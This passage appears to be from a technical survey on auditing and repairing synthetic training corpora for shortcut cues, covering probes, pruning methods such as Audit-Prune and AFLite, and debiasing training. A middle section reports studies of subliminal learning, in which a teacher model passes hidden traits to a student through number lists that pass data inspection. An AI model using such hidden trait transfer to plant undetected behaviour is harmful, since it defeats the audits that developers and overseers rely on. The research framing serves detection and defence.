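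### A probe that copes better with misleading words

A probe can also use more than the surface of a text. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a user's request to an AI system needs outside information, whether it needs any calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, such as by making a booking. They trained the probes on 1,600 requests from benchmarks and language models.

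They also wrote 220 requests with misleading words. One describes a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that answering requires checking live inventory, but the answer is in the request. The table shows how often each predictor got all three labels right. The probe reads the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Predictor | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
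|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| The same counts plus short sequences of letters | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings (numerical summaries from a separate language model) | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probe | 94.0% | 60.5% |

The probe was about 8 points ahead of the best alternative on ordinary requests and about 22 points ahead on misleading ones. It must be using information that the other predictors missed. But its own score was more than 33 points lower on misleading requests than on ordinary ones, so it had also learned some of the same cues. Results with three other language models were similar.

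Choo and colleagues did not test whether the language model uses this information when it chooses a tool. A successful probe, like a successful audit of a corpus, shows only that the information is present. To test for use, they would have to change the relevant internal states and see whether the model chose a different tool, which they leave to future work.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

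In Xin's study, a classifier found a difference that the trained model did not seem to use. A model can also learn something from its training data that tests of the data do not reveal. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*.

In a typical experiment, researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls. They then ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and they discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. Another copy of the model, the student, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the owl much more often than it did before training.

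Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, recount how Cloud and colleagues searched the data for the trait. They asked language models to judge the data, and they put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. Neither method detected the trait.

These tests checked whether the trait was recognisable in the data, not whether the data differed from ordinary random numbers. The data must have differed in some way, or the student could not have learned anything from it. An auditor who also had lists from a copy of the teacher without the instruction might detect the difference with an n-gram source test, but the result would not show that the difference had anything to do with owls. If the whole corpus came from one teacher, she would have no second source to compare it with.

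The student usually has to start from the same model as the teacher. According to Hadley and Gultepe, the trait also does not pass to the student if someone shuffles the numbers within each reply or paraphrases the data. They suggest that the signal depends on accidental connections in the model's weights, which only a close copy would share. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. The effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine. They note that this does not prove that accidental connections are the only cause.

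A teacher and student may not always need the same starting model for a trait to pass between them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the teacher's replies covered a broad range of subjects. Students can also pick up more than the teacher's own trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that training on number lists often made related preferences more likely.

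### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on how the student model is trained. LoRA is a lightweight training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. Its *rank* sets how complex that correction can be. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. Before this training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. Afterward, it did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all the weights directly, the effect disappeared.

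The prompt mattered just as much. In another version, the training examples began with a standard instruction that called the model ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the same instruction came first, but in 13.0% when there was no instruction.

Nief and colleagues also describe earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues that located the signal in a small share of the tokens, where the teacher's instruction makes it predict a different number from an ordinary copy of the model. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded those tokens from training, the trait did not transfer. Finding these tokens requires access to both the instructed teacher and the ordinary copy, which someone who downloads a finished corpus does not have.

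The title's claim that subliminal learning is only a product of LoRA goes further than the evidence. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in models trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose its training method. Results for Llama 3.1 also conflict. Nief and colleagues found no effect, while Hadley and Gultepe, who also used LoRA, produced students that named the teacher's animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples and tuned the training settings for each model, so failing to find the effect in one set-up is weak evidence that it is absent in another.

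A matched control corpus can reveal subliminal learning even when no one can find the signal in the data. The auditor has the same teacher write another set of number lists without the instruction, trains a second student on them and compares the two students' answers. This works only if she thinks to ask about animals and includes the instruction that the students saw in training. Without that instruction, the student that favored wolves would have seemed almost normal.

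## Repairing the corpus and auditing it again

A builder who has found a cue can regenerate the texts, edit or delete the ones she has, or keep the corpus and change how a model trains on it. Regenerating is usually best if she can afford it. Deleting texts shrinks the corpus, and most of the training methods need some description of the cue.

### Generating both classes the same way

Using one generator for both correct and faulty solutions keeps differences between generators out of the corpus. The builder gives one model the same prompt for every problem, collects several solutions to each, and has a program mark them as correct or faulty. She then keeps one correct and one faulty solution per problem. If she kept every solution, most of the faulty ones would belong to hard problems, and a model could learn to spot hard problems instead of mistakes. Wang and colleagues used a similar method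 to build self-generated preference pairs, but with a reward model instead of a checking program.

This method wastes many attempts. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, eight attempts have a 57% chance of including at least one faulty solution, and twenty have an 88% chance. Faulty solutions may still be longer than correct ones, so this corpus also needs an audit.

If a program can plant the mistakes, the builder can write matched pairs that differ only in the intended respect. In the toy corpus, she would take a correct derivation, choose a line at random, change its total and recalculate the lines after it. Both versions have the same wording, which makes "so we get" equally common in each half. Without the recalculation, the next line would still start from the old total, and a model could find the mistake by comparing two numbers instead of adding. The wrong totals should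 also be too high as often as too low, or faulty derivations would tend to end in larger numbers. The main drawback is that planted mistakes may not resemble the ones people and models make.

If the texts come from templates, each template should appear equally often with each label. Prompts should vary too, since a single worked example in each prompt probably contributed to the repeated phrases in AgentDrift. When Namjoo and colleagues generated false answers that had to open with a negation, their prompt listed eight possible openings and limited "No," to at most five of every 20 answers. Strict instructions lead to more rejected output. A program that checked the length and wording of each pair rejected 61 of the 240 pairs the model wrote.

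A builder can also have a second model look for differences between synthetic and real examples. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) created training data for filters that block unsuitable requests to a bank's AI tools. One language model wrote unsuitable requests. Another received each one alongside a real request and had to identify the synthetic one and explain its choice. An optimiser used those explanations to revise the first model's prompt, and the cycle repeated.

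A small filter trained on the final data scored a macro-F1 of 0.92 at detecting attempts to manipulate the AI tool, compared with 0.86 when the generator ran only once. For off-topic requests, the scores were 0.66 and 0.45, and a filter that let everything through would have scored 0.44. The test requests were all real, but only 46 were off-topic.

In this training data, every synthetic request was unsuitable and every real one was harmless, so a request's source still predicted its label. When Lakara and colleagues also tried to improve the second model's prompt, the model drifted from distinguishing real and synthetic requests to distinguishing safe and harmful ones. They could have avoided this confusion by having the generator write harmless requests too.

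### Rewriting texts without changing their labels

Paraphrasing every text with the same model can reduce differences in style, but it can also remove the distinction that the corpus is meant to teach. Suppose a correct program repeats a step while `i < n`, and the builder plants an error in a copy by changing this to `i <= n`, so that the step runs once too often. A language model that rewrites both programs may use the more common `i < n` in each, which makes the copy correct but leaves it labeled "faulty".

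A builder can limit what the rewriting model may change in code, as Xin did. She can also run the same tests on both programs after rewriting and keep the pair only if the correct program still passes and the faulty one still fails.

Restyling can also turn a false statement into a true one. Namjoo and colleagues give the example of a question about whether ostriches bury their heads in the sand. A false answer that has to open with a negation might begin "There is no head-burying behavior", which is true. After the first batch of answers, they added instructions to keep the false claim intact. A language model still judged that 40 of the 111 later pairs in the final set had changed the original claim to some degree. The researchers kept these pairs only after checking every answer against written sources. Of the 240 pairs generated, 131 reached the final set.

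Even a rewrite that preserves the labels may not help on every task. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) tested Razor, an existing method that rewrites training texts. Razor generally improved results on datasets the model had not trained on, but it lowered them on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs, some of which are paraphrases. The paper's own method of altering the data improved results on all of these datasets.

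### Evening out the format, then pruning

When repairing an existing corpus, the builder should make the formatting uniform before deleting anything, because this step removes no examples. She runs every text through the same clean-up program and checks that no letter or digit has changed. This kind of clean-up helped Voznyuk and Grabovoy's detectors on collections without the formatting cue. It is unsuitable where layout carries meaning, as indentation does in Python.

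Pruning means deleting examples until the cue no longer predicts the label. In the toy corpus, "so we get" appears in 4,000 unreliable derivations and 1,000 reliable ones, and "so we have" appears in 1,000 unreliable and 4,000 reliable ones. To make each phrase equally common in both halves, the builder can keep 1,000 derivations from each of the four groups, but she then deletes 6,000 of her 10,000 derivations to remove one cue.

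Namjoo and colleagues propose *Audit-Prune*, which handles several features at once in a corpus of paired answers. It uses the six-feature predictor from their audit.

1. Choose the highest acceptable AUROC and start with all the pairs.
2. Fit the logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight. Note which way each feature leans across the corpus. In TruthfulQA, for example, true answers contain more negations.
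3. Score every pair by how far it reinforces these leanings.
4. Remove the pair with the highest score. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remaining pairs until the cross-validated AUROC is within the limit.
5. Go through the removed pairs and restore each one that leaves the AUROC within the limit. Stop when a full pass restores nothing.

The score in step 3 is

b = Σ |weight| × |difference between the two answers| / standard deviation

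The sum includes only features that differ in the same direction in this pair as in the corpus overall. Suppose negation count has a weight of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, word count has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 4, and true answers tend to have more negations and more words. In one pair, the true answer has one negation and 10 words, and the false answer has no negations and 14 words. The negation count adds 0.8 × 1/0.5 = 1.6 to the sum, and the word count adds nothing because the true answer is the shorter one in this pair.

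In another pair, the true answer has no negation and 12 words, and the false one has one negation and 8 words. This pair scores only 0.1 × 4/4 = 0.1, so Audit-Prune would remove the first pair long before this one. The second pair is useful because it contradicts the negation cue.

With a limit of 0.53, Audit-Prune cut TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476, and the AUROC fell from 0.715 to 0.528, with an interval from 0.503 to 0.557. Refitting after each removal was necessary, because when Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and removed them in that order, the AUROC never fell below 0.583. The final step restored 89 pairs. The method does not always find the largest acceptable set, since a limit of 0.56 kept 536 pairs and a looser limit of 0.57 kept only 497.

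### Training on the pruned pairs

To find out whether pruning helps a model learn, Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers to tell true answers from false ones. Each was a logistic regression on a different language model's internal representation of an answer. The test sets were the 131 reversed-cue pairs and the 131 natural pairs on neutral topics. The table shows the average accuracy of the nine classifiers; chance is 50%.

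| Training data | Reversed-cue pairs | Natural pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 790 pairs | 48.6% | 62.9% |
| Random sets of 476 pairs | 42.9% | 61.4% |
| The 476 pairs left by Audit-Prune | 58.5% | 60.6% |

Eight of the nine classifiers scored higher on the reversed-cue pairs when trained on the pruned set than when trained on all the pairs, and five of these gains were statistically significant. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still worse than guessing. None of the changes on the natural pairs was significant. But with only 131 of these pairs, each classifier's score has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the test could have missed a modest loss.

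After training on the pruned data, the six-feature predictor still chose the wrong answer in all 131 reversed-cue pairs. The features barely predicted the right answer in the pruned pairs, but they must still have correlated with it slightly in the old direction. That is enough to get every pair wrong when the test answers have the cue in an extreme form.

### Pruning without a list of cues

Audit-Prune can target only the cues its features describe. AFLite, introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019), does not need a list of cues. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested it more widely. The builder first trains a neural network on a small sample, sets that sample aside, and uses the network to turn every other example into a list of numbers. She then trains many linear classifiers on random parts of the data and uses each one to predict the labels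 of the rest. An example's *predictability score* is the share of these predictions that are right. She deletes the most predictable examples and repeats the scoring and deletion until few examples score above a chosen limit or the corpus reaches its minimum size.

AFLite kept 182,000 of SNLI's 550,000 examples. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on them and tested it on the HANS pairs with full word overlap but no entailment. It scored 94.1%, compared with 88.4% after training on all of SNLI and 56.6% after training on a random set of the same size. But on examples that require knowledge of the world, it scored higher after training on the random set (56.4%) than on the filtered set (53.9%).

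With a stricter limit, AFLite kept only 92,000 examples, and human accuracy on the filtered test examples was 77.8%, compared with 88.1% on the originals. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may delete examples that are simply easy.

Namjoo and colleagues also ran AFLite on TruthfulQA. With 476 pairs left, their six-feature predictor had an AUROC of 0.603, compared with 0.528 after Audit-Prune. This comparison favours Audit-Prune because the predictor uses the same features that guided Audit-Prune's pruning. AFLite may have removed cues that those features cannot measure. It may also have removed pairs that its classifiers got right through factual knowledge.

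### Training against a known cue

The builder can also keep every example and change the training. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a model that uses only the cue, and then freeze it. While the main model trains, they add the two models' log-probabilities and rescale the result so that the probabilities sum to 1:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here *p* and *b* are the probabilities from the main model and the cue-only model, respectively. Training computes the loss from p̂ but updates only the main model. The builder discards the cue-only model after training.

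Take an unreliable toy derivation that ends with "so we get". The cue-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, and the untrained main model gives it 0.5. The combined probability is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The example therefore contributes 1 − 0.8, or 0.2, to the gradient, instead of 0.5 as in ordinary training. For an exception to the cue, the combined probability is 0.2 and the contribution is 0.8. Across the corpus, the net contribution in favour of the phrase averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8, which is zero, compared with 0.3 in ordinary training, so the gradient no longer pushes the main model to learn the phrase.

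The contributions that favour checking the arithmetic have an average of 0.32, the same as in ordinary training once a model has learned the phrase. The method therefore blocks the cue without strengthening the signal for the intended mechanism. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the method effectively reduces the amount of training data, because examples that a model can solve using the cue contribute so little.

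They tested the method on MultiNLI after adding a token to each hypothesis that matched the label 80% of the time.

| Training | Token random in the test | Token matches the label 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 86.5% |
| With the cue-only model | 76.3% | 81.3% |
| Ordinary, on data with random tokens | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The method recovered most of the accuracy that the cue had cost, though the model did worse on tests that still contained the cue.

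The formula assumes that, for a given label, the cue is independent of the rest of the example. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding a second token that showed whether the first was reliable. Where the first token was random, the main model learned to cancel out the cue-only model. When used on its own, the main model then assigned an average probability of 22.5%, instead of one third, to the label that the first token suggested.

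Letting the main model learn how much weight to give the cue-only model raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%. On some other datasets, the main model learned to give the cue-only model almost no weight. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to prevent this, but they chose its strength using the test data, so those results are probably too high.

A simpler alternative is to weight each example by 1 − *b*, where *b* is the cue-only model's probability for the correct label. This did slightly better than adding log-probabilities for BERT trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS (69.2% against 67.9%). It did much worse when the planted token only ruled out one of the three labels (70.4% against 77.3%), because the cue-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% in nearly every example, making the weights nearly equal.

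### Recent training methods

Newer methods share some of these limits. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) notes that a separate cue-only model increases the compute needed for training. *DBR* (2025) masks likely shortcut words and trains the model to make similar predictions with and without them, but a builder still has to identify those words.

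Another approach trains a first model normally, then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong when training a second. This assumes the first model gets the exceptions to the cue wrong. Singh found that the approach can fail when the cue is too easy to learn. When capitals marked 99% of the reviews, the first Llama model made only 7 mistakes in 10,000 training examples. The second scored 67.9% on unaltered reviews, slightly below the 69.6% from ordinary training.

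Singh's own method penalises a model when its internal representations of the cue and the task align, and it raised the score to 79.6%. However, all four gains Singh reports for it are exactly 10.0 points, and the plots of variation between training runs are labelled "illustrative". Other researchers would need to reproduce the result before a builder relied on it.

Some methods repair a model after it has learned the shortcut. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) retrain the model's last layer on examples it has not seen, because it may have memorised the training examples. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) compresses the change that fine-tuning made to the weights by dropping its weaker components, where the paper locates the shortcut. This method needs no retraining, but the paper predicts that it cannot separate the shortcut from the task if the data taught only the shortcut. In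 that case, the builder has to repair the corpus instead.

### How a repair can mislead

A low score after pruning shows that one predictor can no longer use the cue, but another may still find one. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with representations from three models of increasing strength. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa scored 72.0% on the original data, 53.6% after the weakest filter and 48.5% after the strongest. The weakest filter deleted three quarters of the training examples but still left more cues in the hypotheses than the strongest did. Deleting the words that one classifier relies on has the same weakness, as Verma found when the style of the fake-news articles survived the loss of 1,000 words.

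Pruning can also change what a corpus covers. The pruned TruthfulQA keeps at least one pair from each of the 37 categories, but only 1 of 10 on politics and 3 of 16 on nutrition. It keeps all 11 questions about the speaker's location. Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad, which is true of the benchmark's two main question types but not of its smaller categories. A builder can set a minimum for each category before pruning, but may then have to accept a higher AUROC.

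Some of the deleted examples may contain legitimate evidence. In TruthfulQA, pruning negations removes some of the most natural true answers. Deleting every predictable example from a corpus of unsafe code would likewise remove the most obvious dangerous commands.

### The second audit

The AUROC of 0.528 for the pruned TruthfulQA was measured on the same pairs, with the same features, that guided the pruning, so it probably understates the shortcuts that remain. A second audit needs fresh data and a different predictor.

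If the builder has changed the generator, she can generate new texts with it about new problems and audit those. If she has pruned the corpus, she needs pairs that she set aside before pruning. She trains the predictor on the pruned corpus and tests it on those pairs, where the cue is still strong. An AUROC above 0.5 means that the predictor can still learn some of the cue from the pruned corpus. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a slight leaning can give as high a value as a strong one. She should therefore also calculate the usable information, which takes the predictor's confidence into account.

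The new predictor should be able to find cues the old one could not. After pruning with surface features, for example, she could run the n-gram source test. If she can remove the information the task requires, such as the numbers in the toy derivations, she can also safely use a large neural classifier. She should then train a model on the repaired corpus and repeat the counterfactual edits, since the repair is meant to change what a model learns.

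She also needs to decide in advance when to stop. She could stop when the upper end of the 95% interval is below a chosen limit for every predictor in the second audit. With a limit of 0.55, the pruned TruthfulQA would narrowly fail, because its interval reaches 0.557. An interval that extends about 0.02 on either side of the estimate requires roughly 1,600 independent texts from each class. To choose the limit, she can plant cues of different strengths in copies of the corpus and find the weakest one that a trained model uses.

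If the corpus fails the audit, she has to test the next repair on new texts, because repeated attempts on the same texts could eventually succeed by luck. She should stop pruning and return to the generator if a category falls below its minimum, or if people find the remaining examples much harder than the originals.
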